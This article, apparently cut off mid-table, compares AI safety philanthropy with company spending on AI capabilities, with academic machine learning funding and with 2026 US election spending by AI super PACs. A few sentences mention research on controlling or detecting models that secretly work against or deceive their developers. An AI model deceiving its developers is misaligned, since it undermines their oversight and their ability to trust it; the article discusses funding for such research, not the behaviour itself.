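Capital expenditure also counts the full price of an asset in the year of purchase, even though the company will use it for years. Google said that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the same split applied to all four companies' $730 billion (the middle of their guidance), the equipment would cost $475 billion, or $79 billion for each year of use, and the data centres would cost $255 billion, or between $6 billion and $37 billion a year. Together, the 2026 investment would cost about $85–116 billion per year of use, which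 is 48 to 84 times safety philanthropy.

That calculation leaves out equipment bought in earlier years and still in use, so it understates the four companies' computing costs for 2026. It also leaves out other companies, such as SpaceX, whose capital spending Tully describes as "mushrooming". But it shows how much of the 400 to 1 ratio comes from companies paying for equipment upfront.

The donors' commitments have a similar but smaller problem. If Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants all run for two years, the highest estimate of philanthropy falls from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year. Dividing the companies' full capital expenditure by $1.3 billion gives a ratio of about 560 to 1, but this spreads only the donors' money over time, and a fair comparison would treat both sides' money the same way.

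Adding capital expenditure to the labs' costs would count some money twice. Anthropic has promised to pay Google about $121.3 billion for cloud computing, and Google buys chips and builds data centres partly to supply such customers. The same computers appear once in Google's capital expenditure and again, as rent, in Anthropic's operating costs.

### The ratios side by side

| Measure of capabilities spending | Sum per year, $ billion | Multiple of 2026 safety philanthropy |
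|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own capital expenditure (first half of 2026, doubled) | 1 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Anthropic's research and development (first half of 2026, doubled) | 19.5 | 11–14 |
| Research and development at Anthropic and OpenAI (rough guess from third-quarter costs) | 90 | 50–65 |
| Four companies' 2026 capital expenditure, spread over the years of use | 85–116 | 48–84 |
| All operating costs of Anthropic and OpenAI (third quarter, times four) | 164 | 91–120 |
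| Four companies' 2026 capital expenditure in full | 720–740 | 400–540 |

The outspending argument starts from the premise that AI companies and their investors spend at least 100 times as much as the safety donors. Capital expenditure easily exceeds that multiple, and the two labs' operating costs just about reach it. Their research spending falls short, though adding Google DeepMind, Meta and others might push it past 100. For comparing who can hire more researchers, a multiple between 50 and 100 is a better guide than 400, because the larger figure includes spending on things like warehouses and rented database servers, which doesn't pay for AI research staff.

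The ratio of capital spending by the four companies to AI safety philanthropy has probably fallen since 2024. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies' capital expenditure was about $250 billion that year. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety, so the ratio was at most 1,500 to 1, and counting other donors would lower it a little. By 2026 the companies' spending had nearly tripled, while Coefficient Giving's commitments had grown about sixfold. The difference in dollars still grew, from about $250 billion to more than $700 billion.

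Spending at the labs has risen faster than capital expenditure. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the quarterly figure as $9.863 billion. Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year. Unless philanthropy keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, the gap between it and the labs' spending will widen again.

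### The 10,000 to 1 claim

Capital expenditure, at $740 billion, is about 410 times safety philanthropy, at $1.8 billion. People who think that society neglects AI safety often say that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable. At that ratio, $1.8 billion of safety philanthropy would imply $18 trillion of capabilities spending in a single year, more than half of US economic output. Capital expenditure of $740 billion would imply only $74 million of safety philanthropy, less than half of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024.

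The claim is a little closer to the truth if safety includes only technical research, which someone could argue for because policy work and training don't make any system safer by themselves. Coefficient Giving put $157 million into technical AI safety in 2025. Even dividing the companies' much larger 2026 investment by that one funder's 2025 grants gives less than 5,000 to 1. Limiting safety to technical research while counting warehouses as capabilities spending is also inconsistent. If only technical research counted on both sides, the comparison would be with the labs' research budgets, and the ratio would be in the hundreds at most.

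The ratio reaches 10,000 only if it compares spending over different periods. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of future leases and similar obligations. Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion makes almost $2 trillion, about 12,600 times Coefficient Giving's $157 million. But this compares up to two decades of planned spending with one year of one funder's grants, and it counts both Anthropic's contract with Google and what Google will buy to fulfil it.

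The gap is also large in all-time totals. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies have made a little over $2 trillion of capital investments since they were founded, including Amazon's earliest warehouses. Safety donors will have committed roughly $2.3–2.8 billion by the end of 2026, which makes the ratio between 700 and 900 to 1.

The claim might have been closer to the truth when safety spending was very small. But even in 2017, when safety spending was $9 million, the claim would have been true only if companies had spent $90 billion on capabilities. That is hard to believe, because AI was then a small part of what technology companies did.

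### What the labs spend on safety themselves

Philanthropy pays for only part of the world's safety work, because the frontier labs also employ safety researchers. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a safety budget, a current count of safety staff or the share of computing used for safety research. The figures from Anthropic's filing break down costs by type, such as research or serving customers, but don't separate out safety work.

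Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in its prospectus because it wants to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right, the prospectus is a poor guide to the company's safety spending. But without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is understating a large effort or accurately describing a small one.

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in July 2023, when it announced a team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

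Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the 20% figure would have been misleading by 2026, because it applied to the computing OpenAI had in 2023, not to what it would buy later. If its spending on computing tripled every year, it was 27 times as high after three years, so a fifth of the 2023 level would be less than 1% of the 2026 level.

Outsiders know equally little about safety headcount. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's estimate, now more than two years old, and it depends on who counts as a safety researcher, which OpenAI and its critics could reasonably dispute.

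Still, the labs' unreported safety spending could be large. If Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $90 billion a year on research, 2% of that would equal the highest estimate of safety philanthropy. At Anthropic's rate of at least $1.2 million per person per year, 200 safety researchers would cost at least $240 million a year, excluding computing. The labs may well spend more on safety than all donors combined, but nobody outside the labs can show that they do.

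A published figure would also be hard to interpret, because some research improves safety and capabilities at once. Training models to follow instructions is the clearest example. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To fix this, developers collect examples of good answers and ask people to rank the model's attempts. They train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second.

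Training a model to do what people ask and to refuse to help with crimes is safety work, because it makes the model less dangerous. It also turned language models into products. In 2022 OpenAI researchers compared GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), with a model trained this way that had only 1.3 billion. People preferred the smaller model's answers, so the training had made the model more useful to them than a hundredfold increase in size had.

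Other work also serves both safety and commercial goals. Research on why a model makes mistakes can make it both safer and more reliable for customers, and protecting a model from thieves keeps it away from terrorists as well as competitors. Safety and commercial work are even harder to separate at Anthropic, because the company's stated purpose could cover nearly everything it does. According to its prospectus, that purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

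One reasonable test is whether a company with no concern about severe risks would still pay for the work. It would train its models to follow instructions, because customers wouldn't buy them otherwise. It would have much less reason to study how to control a model that is secretly working against its developers, at least until such a model cost it a lot of money. By this test, most instruction training counts as capabilities spending, even though it makes models safer. The test requires a judgment about motives, so two careful people could reach very different estimates of what the same lab spends on each.

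## How does safety philanthropy compare with the funding of academic machine learning?

Safety donors pay for only a small part of university machine learning research. Their grants to universities probably came to around $60 million in 2025, while a single US agency planned to spend $965 million on AI. But safety donors probably pay for more than half of the alignment research done outside companies. These sums are more relevant than the labs' budgets to the charge that safety donors have bought expert opinion, because the experts whom journalists and legislators consult about AI are often academics.

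### Governments and university donors

The agency is the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research. The $965 million is its plan for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, as given in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). It includes education and computing facilities as well as research grants.

Other agencies fund AI too. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026), an annual account of federal computing research, lists $2.36 billion for AI programmes in fiscal 2025 and $1.83 billion for the AI part of other programmes, such as robotics and data analysis, for a total of $4.19 billion. University machine learning receives much less than that. The National Institutes of Health account for $1.26 billion, and a lot of this presumably pays for medical research that uses AI as a tool. The military and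 the Department of Energy account for about $1.5 billion, but they also fund companies and their own laboratories. A reasonable guess for federal funding of university machine learning is $2 billion a year.

NSF's funding for AI may shrink. The Trump administration asked for $655 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2027, about a third less than in 2025. But its requests have been a poor guide to what Congress does. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $3.9 billion for all of NSF, and Congress provided $8.75 billion.

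Public funding outside the United States is harder to compare. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI, some of which goes to companies. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, announced about £117 million for 12 doctoral training centres in AI in 2023 and £80 million for nine AI research hubs in 2024, both spread over several years. China publishes no comparable total. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research and development in 2018, not the tens of billions often quoted. Like the US total, that estimate covers much more than universities.

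Some of the largest private gifts to university computing are unrelated to severe risks. Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave MIT $350 million for a college of computing in 2018, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). That was more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety in 2025. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $40 million for a computing school at the University of Washington and $125 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory.

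### Company money

Nobody appears to have added up what companies give to academic machine learning, partly because so much of it isn't cash. Companies pay for doctoral fellowships, lend computing power, give access to their models, and employ professors part-time. They also share the cost of public projects, such as an effort led by the Allen Institute to build open AI models for science, which received $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chip maker Nvidia. In 2024 Amazon promised $110 million, much of it as computing credits, for university research on its AI chips. In 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to a group of research institutions, most of them universities.

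Without a total, the best evidence comes from counting people and papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made an early count in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies. They found such funding for 77 people and none for 72. The other 118 had not published enough information to tell.

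Of the faculty with known funding, 52% had received money directly from these companies. That could be too high, since professors who win company awards have a reason to advertise them. The share of all 267 faculty is 29%, which is a safer minimum. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate fellowships and past jobs, including internships, the share rose to 84% of those with known histories, or 47% of all 267.

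These figures count a summer internship fifteen years ago the same as a large current grant, and the four departments are among the richest in the field. The authors say that their results do not generalise to all academics and that they cannot prove any intention to influence research. They argue that funding can skew a field's research even without such an intention, because researchers learn which questions attract money.

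They were most worried about academics who study the ethics of AI. Of the 33 ethics authors with known funding, 19 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among AI faculty with known funding (48 of 83). These figures are therefore no evidence that companies singled out the people most likely to criticise them. They fit the simpler explanation that companies fund AI researchers in general, some of whom also write about ethics.

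Company funding looks smaller when measured by the number of papers it supports. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses funding data, taken mainly from acknowledgements, for 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the rest named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

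These percentages are a lower bound. Authors sometimes forget to thank a funder, and a paper co-written by a company's salaried scientist may not list the company as a funder. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, because the database didn't cover it.

Studies of authors' employers show a similar rise and fall. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since dropped. This may be partly because the labs now keep more of their results private or publish them on their own websites. The conferences also grew tenfold over the decade, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer company papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge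 Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists an earlier study by Färber and Tampakis (2024), which used a different sample and found that companies contributed to only about 7% of papers. That sample had 72,000 papers by academics alone, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 by companies alone.

Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no named funder. This may be because companies pick strong researchers, and they also release tools that many papers cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Funding type explains less than 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas put it at 13.3%, but they reached that figure by reading the correlation of 0.133 as a percentage instead of squaring it.

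If funding were proportional to acknowledgements in papers, companies would give universities about a fifth as much as public bodies and nonprofits do. Using a guess of $2 billion a year in US federal funding, companies would give $400 million, between six and seven times the $60 million from safety donors. This crude estimate is probably too low because it ignores free computing and counts only American public money. Still, the ratio in universities is probably far below the 400 to 1 for capital expenditure, hardly any of which goes to professors.

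### Safety grants to universities

Donors committed $505 million to AI safety in 2025, most of it to recipients outside universities. The total equals about half of NSF's AI budget, or an eighth of federal spending on AI research.

Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical safety is the part of safety philanthropy most relevant to academics. Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish how much of this went to universities, but if a third did, that would be about $52 million. It has funded academics since at least 2016, when it gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Early in 2025 it opened a $40 million competition for technical safety research, in which academics competed with nonprofits and independent researchers.

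Schmidt Sciences announced its $10 million programme in February 2025 with 27 projects, mostly at universities, for an average of about $370,000 each. OpenAI gave some of the researchers access to its models, so even a foundation-funded programme can depend on a company.

A third route goes through the government. In 2023 NSF opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. It paid for research on making machine-learning systems behave safely, including in conditions their designers didn't foresee. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years and announced $10.9 million of awards in the first. Those first-year awards equal about 1% of what NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025, and the donors paid for only part of the programme.

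The NSF programme is still a useful test of how donors' money influences research. The donors helped choose the subject, which probably led some professors to write proposals they would not otherwise have written. But NSF chose the winners through its usual peer review, so applicants had to persuade other scientists that their work was sound and had little to gain from telling donors what they wanted to hear. Coefficient Giving's own grants lack this safeguard because its staff pick the recipients.

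### How many academics could the grants reach?

The average NSF research grant, across all fields, is worth $192,400 a year. Dividing the safety money by this amount gives a rough estimate of how many academics could each run a project with that money. Suppose 5,000 academics worldwide lead machine learning groups. The true number is probably higher, since the four departments in *The Grey Hoodie Project* alone had 135 AI faculty.

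| Assumption | Safety money for universities, $ million | Academics with a grant | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: a third of Coefficient Giving's technical safety money | 15 | 80 | 2% |
| 2025: a third of that money, plus Schmidt Sciences | 62 | 320 | 6% |
| 2025: all of that money, plus Schmidt Sciences | 167 | 870 | 17% |

The last row deliberately overstates the reach, because it assumes that nonprofits receive nothing. The other rows probably overstate it too, because they treat commitments as if donors paid them within the year. Including smaller donors would add a little.

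Counting papers leads to a similar answer. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at AI conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Donors funded far fewer papers than this, since companies write many of the safety papers and ordinary public grants support others.

A donor can pay for a workshop, a student's summer project or a year's fellowship for a fraction of a $192,400 research grant, and one professor with a grant may train a dozen students. The number of academics who have ever received support from a safety donor must therefore be larger than the table suggests. The table also understates how many have received support from companies, as the fellowships and jobs counted in *The Grey Hoodie Project* show.

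Safety donors may soon matter much more to universities. Their 2026 total of $1.37–1.79 billion is more than NSF planned to spend on AI in 2025. If a tenth of it reached universities, they would get $137–179 million, two or three times the estimate for 2025. If Congress also agreed to cut NSF's AI funding to $655 million, that amount would be more than a fifth of what NSF spends on AI. A young professor choosing a research topic in 2027 could then have a strong financial reason to choose safety.

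### The alignment subfield

Companies do a large part of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers work on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, from a set of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies account for 255 of the 693 papers on safety and reliability, or 37%, and for 29% of all generative AI papers. Much of their safety work is on alignment and model testing.

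These counts use broad definitions of safety. A paper on why an image classifier fails in fog might qualify, though its author may have no connection to safety donors such as Coefficient Giving. Alignment research itself is a much smaller field, especially research on models that might deceive their developers. It has had few funders besides the labs and the safety donors.

The main public alternative is the government AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and do research with their own staff. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest, with about £66 million a year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The National Science and Technology Council puts that agency's entire AI research budget for fiscal 2025 at about $55 million, of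 which the centre can have received only part.

The three governments spent about $150 million a year, counting all of the $55 million. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences alone committed slightly more, $167 million, to technical safety in 2025. The donors' share of alignment research is probably higher than this comparison suggests, because the institutes spend much of their money on other work, such as testing whether models can help with cyberattacks. But the comparison also leaves out the university salaries and ordinary public grants of professors who work on alignment, which would lower the donors' share. "More than half" is a reasonable guess for the donors' share of the work outside companies, but no published accounts could confirm it.

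A single academic grant can combine money from governments, companies and a safety donor. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research whose backers included the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic and the safety donor Schmidt Sciences.

The donor argument is therefore much weaker against some groups of experts than others. A survey of everyone who publishes at the big machine learning conferences mostly reaches people whom safety donors have never paid, and who are more likely to have had money from a technology company. By contrast, a large share of the alignment researchers who sign an open letter will owe their salaries to a safety donor or a frontier lab. That alone doesn't show that their opinions were bought, but readers can check their judgement against that of academics outside the subfield.

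## Who spent more on the 2026 US elections?

Leading the Future, the main network of groups that want light regulation of AI, spent $37.6 million on races for Congress in the 2026 election cycle. Its rival Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, spent $26.4 million. That ratio, about 1.4 to 1, is far smaller than the ratios for research or data centres. The industry's lead is probably larger in state elections, where Meta funds its own committees.

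These sums count independent expenditures, which is money the super PACs spent for or against named candidates, mostly on advertising. Super PACs must report this spending within a day or two but report their donations and cash much less often, so the spending figures run to early December, while many of the donation and cash figures stop at the end of September.

### How money moves through the two networks

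Three households supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future wants a single federal standard for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its organisers copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, rewarding allies in both parties and punishing candidates who want rules the industry opposes.

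Leading the Future's lead committee collects donations and passes them to two others: Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Someone checking who paid for a Think Big advertisement will find Leading the Future among the committee's donors, and must then look up Leading the Future's donors to find Horowitz. A fourth committee, Building the Future, started advertising in mid-October for a candidate friendly to data centres. Transformer's *Building the Future*, a page from a news site's campaign finance tracker, shows that the committee had reported no donations by the end of September, so voters could not learn from those filings who was paying.

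The network's purchases are harder to see. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the center's complaint to the Federal Election Commission, in which it alleges that American Mission and Think Big paid for goods and services through shell companies to hide their spending.

Public First has a nonprofit at the top instead of a super PAC. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one called Public First that works with both parties. A super PAC must name its donors, but it can do this by naming the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*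 fairly criticises this arrangement.

The pro-safety network's three super PACs raised about $30 million, excluding transfers among them. At least $23 million of that came from Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The original donors of nearly four-fifths of the network's election money are therefore not public. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, Build American AI, but the donors behind Leading the Future's election spending are mostly on record.

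### Why the announced totals are so high

Both networks have announced far more money than their super PACs have reported. By Leading the Future's own account, reported by the news site NOTUS, the network and its nonprofits raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and ended the year with $70 million in cash. The filings for that year showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

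The gap between the two cash figures is probably money held by the nonprofits, which do not report to the election regulator. If both figures are right, the nonprofits held about $20 million. The network had announced another $55 million that was not in the bank, either because it had spent the money or because it had never received it. The super PACs had spent only about $1 million by then, and the nonprofits are unlikely to have spent the rest in a few months.

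Promised donations that had not yet been paid could account for most of the missing $55 million. Andreessen and Horowitz paid half of their $50 million in February 2026, after the $125 million announcement, and Brockman later withdrew a promise of a further $25 million. If the network had already counted both sums, they would explain $50 million of the gap, but this is a guess.

Axios reported that the announced total had passed $140 million by April, while the lead committee's filings showed $75.5 million through the end of March. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, noted that the latest $15 million in announced fundraising came only from Andreessen and Horowitz, and said it was unclear whether this was new money or part of what they had already promised (*Press Releases*, 2026). Filed donations then nearly stopped, and the lead committee's total in December was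 about the same as in March.

Public First Action announced in June that it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave it another $20 million three weeks later, which would bring the total to at least $100 million unless the $80 million already included a promise of that gift. In July, the nonprofit announced $15 million in support for a dozen Republican members of Congress, but by December Defending Our Values, the network's Republican arm, had spent only $7.9 million on all its candidates. The nonprofit may have spent the rest on advertisements about issues, which don't count as election spending, or may not have spent it.

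By the end of June, the two networks had spent at least $44 million on candidates out of the more than $200 million they said they had raised, according to a CNBC analysis in *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The networks' fundraising announcements are therefore a poor measure of their election spending.

### Anthropic's gifts

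Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts are only for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence any federal, state or local election. Early reports treated the first gift as campaign money, as in Bloomberg Government's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

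If the group has kept to that condition, Public First's $26.4 million of election spending includes none of the $40 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, calls Anthropic the network's chief funder. That may be true of the nonprofit, but the donors who paid for most of the network's election advertising are unknown. Campaign Legal Center similarly describes its total for "Big AI", over $180 million, as an open effort to elect candidates, although Anthropic's share came with a ban on that use.

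The gifts could still have helped the election campaign indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's staff and offices, other donors' money can go to super PACs. Tax law also bars this kind of nonprofit from making election campaigning its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that people usually take this to mean campaigning must be less than half of its spending. Each dollar Public First Action spends on education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. However, the $23 million it sent to super PACs is less than a third of what it says it raised, so it may not have needed the higher limit.

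Anthropic's staff can give to super PACs as individuals, and White's tracker lists $3.15 million from six employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and almost as much from an engineer, Peter Lofgren. The company has also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can donate directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily and may each give at most $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026), so it will stay small next to the super PACs.

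### What each side raised, spent and had left

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, including nonprofits | over $140 million by April 2026 | over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Raised by super PACs | $76–81 million | about $30 million |
| Spent on congressional races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
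| Left in super PACs | just over $20 million | under $2 million |

The figures for the network's spending and the $80.8 million upper estimate of money raised come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, another page of White's tracker. The donors listed there gave only about $76 million. The difference of about $5 million matches the size of each transfer from the lead committee to Think Big, so the tracker's total may include one of those transfers as a new donation.

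The cash figures are less certain. White's tracker shows zero cash for both networks, which must be a gap in its data. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, says Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Sataua gives $34 million in late October, and the network spent only about $3 million more on candidates after that. Either the two figures cover different committees or the network spent about $10 million on other things in the final days. Public First's figure combines two committees' cash at the end of September with a third's at the end of June. It leaves out whatever the nonprofit still holds, which could be tens of millions of dollars.

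Leading the Future raised at least 2.5 times as much as Public First's super PACs but spent only 1.4 times as much on candidates. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* described safety groups as far behind in fundraising. That was true of the super PACs, but the fundraising gap was little help in predicting who would spend more in a given race.

The two sides' spending on congressional races was fairly close. White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent $64 million of that, and other committees spent the remaining $15 million. More than $5 million of that $15 million supported Bores, so it belongs on the safety side. If all the rest did too, safety groups would have spent slightly more than Leading the Future. If all the rest was pro-industry, the industry side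 would have spent almost one and a half times as much as the safety side.

Both sides' spending was also small. The advertising research firm AdImpact expected political advertisers to spend $11.6 billion on the midterms, according to The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*. The AI groups' $79 million is less than 1% of that, and less than half of the $170 million that crypto groups spent.

### State elections and smaller groups

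Meta has concentrated on the states, where most American AI law has come from so far. Its fund probably totals $65 million. The Daily Signal reports that amount across four committees, and an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a California committee. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) also lists $45 million for the Project, but it lists another $65 million for two other committees, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Those figures add up to $110 million, probably because the Republican and Democratic committees draw on the same money and some of it is counted twice.

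It is unclear how much of that money Meta's committees spent. The anonymous tracker had found only $1.9 million by June. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a Tech Oversight Project count of more than $20 million in state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google. The two companies also created a $10 million committee for California's legislative elections, which may explain part of the difference.

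Leading the Future is also active in state elections. It endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, spent $800,000 on the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and promised $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to federal rules that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future supports such rules. Donalds was the Republican front-runner, and at least one of the networks was probably backing him to gain goodwill from a likely governor rather than because of his views on AI.

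Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives founded in June 2026, opposes Leading the Future with far less money. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, John O'Farrell. It had nearly $400,000 in cash at the end of June, so it matters mostly as a sign that support for regulation extends beyond Anthropic. On the other side, Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help.

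### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that puts safety requirements on developers of the most capable AI models. The district is safely Democratic, so the June 2026 Democratic primary effectively chose its next member of Congress.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores through Think Big. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.0 million supporting him, nearly all of it after March. The nonprofit Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy almost $10 million between April and June. Another $3.3 million came through the Public First super PAC, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff, several of whom gave in the two weeks or so before the vote. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

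Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than these figures imply. The difference probably comes from the data on Public First. White's tracker still showed $13.2 million for Bores in October, and adding $8.1 million gives exactly Sledge's total. With Transformer's later count of $15.0 million, the total is about $23.2 million. White's figure may omit some reports from the last days of the campaign, since the anonymous tracker recorded a further $1.36 million for Bores on 22 June alone.

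Neither total includes everyone in the AI fight. Jenkins, using White's data in August, reported that three AI-focused groups had spent nearly $19 million for Bores. Public First's share in that data was about $13 million and Guardrails Alliance's was $285,000, so a third group must have spent more than $5 million. With Transformer's higher figure for Public First, the sums are:

- For Bores: $15.0 million + $0.3 million + about $5.5 million = about $20.8 million
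- Against Bores: about $8.2 million
- Together: about $29 million, out of more than $40 million of outside money in the race

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two and a half to one, but he lost. The result counts somewhat against the idea that safety donors can buy political outcomes, but this was a single close race, and Bores might have finished much further behind without the money.

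The result was not much of a victory for the industry either. Leading the Future kept Bores, the author of a law it disliked, out of Congress, but the seat went to another Democrat who had promised action on AI safety. Bores told Jenkins that the race had turned a "minor or latent issue" into a prominent one. Losing candidates often make such claims, but the spending did bring national coverage to a local primary.

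The larger purpose may have been to frighten other legislators. If what happened to Bores dissuades a state politician from sponsoring an AI bill, the $8 million was cheap, though that effect won't be visible in election results. Public First's spending counters the threat by giving the same politician reason to expect help. In both cases, whether Bores won matters less than whether other politicians believe the two sides would spend again.

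### Safe seats and competitive ones

A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that Fairshake did this. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. They won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million backed losing candidates. White finds the same pattern for the AI groups, whose candidates won the safe races, while most of the groups' money in competitive races backed candidates who lost.

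Leading the Future's first successes came in easy races. American Mission spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober and $510,000 on Jessica Steinmann in Republican primaries in Texas. Both won a majority and so avoided a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concludes from this that neither race was ever close. The Illinois primaries in March were harder, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" there.

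After June the networks mostly avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their election spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that the industry had realised how unpopular AI was. The networks may simply have preferred primaries because the same money has more effect where there are fewer voters and less advertising.

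Sataua's results and the two trackers' spending figures cover five of the competitive races in November:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th district | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
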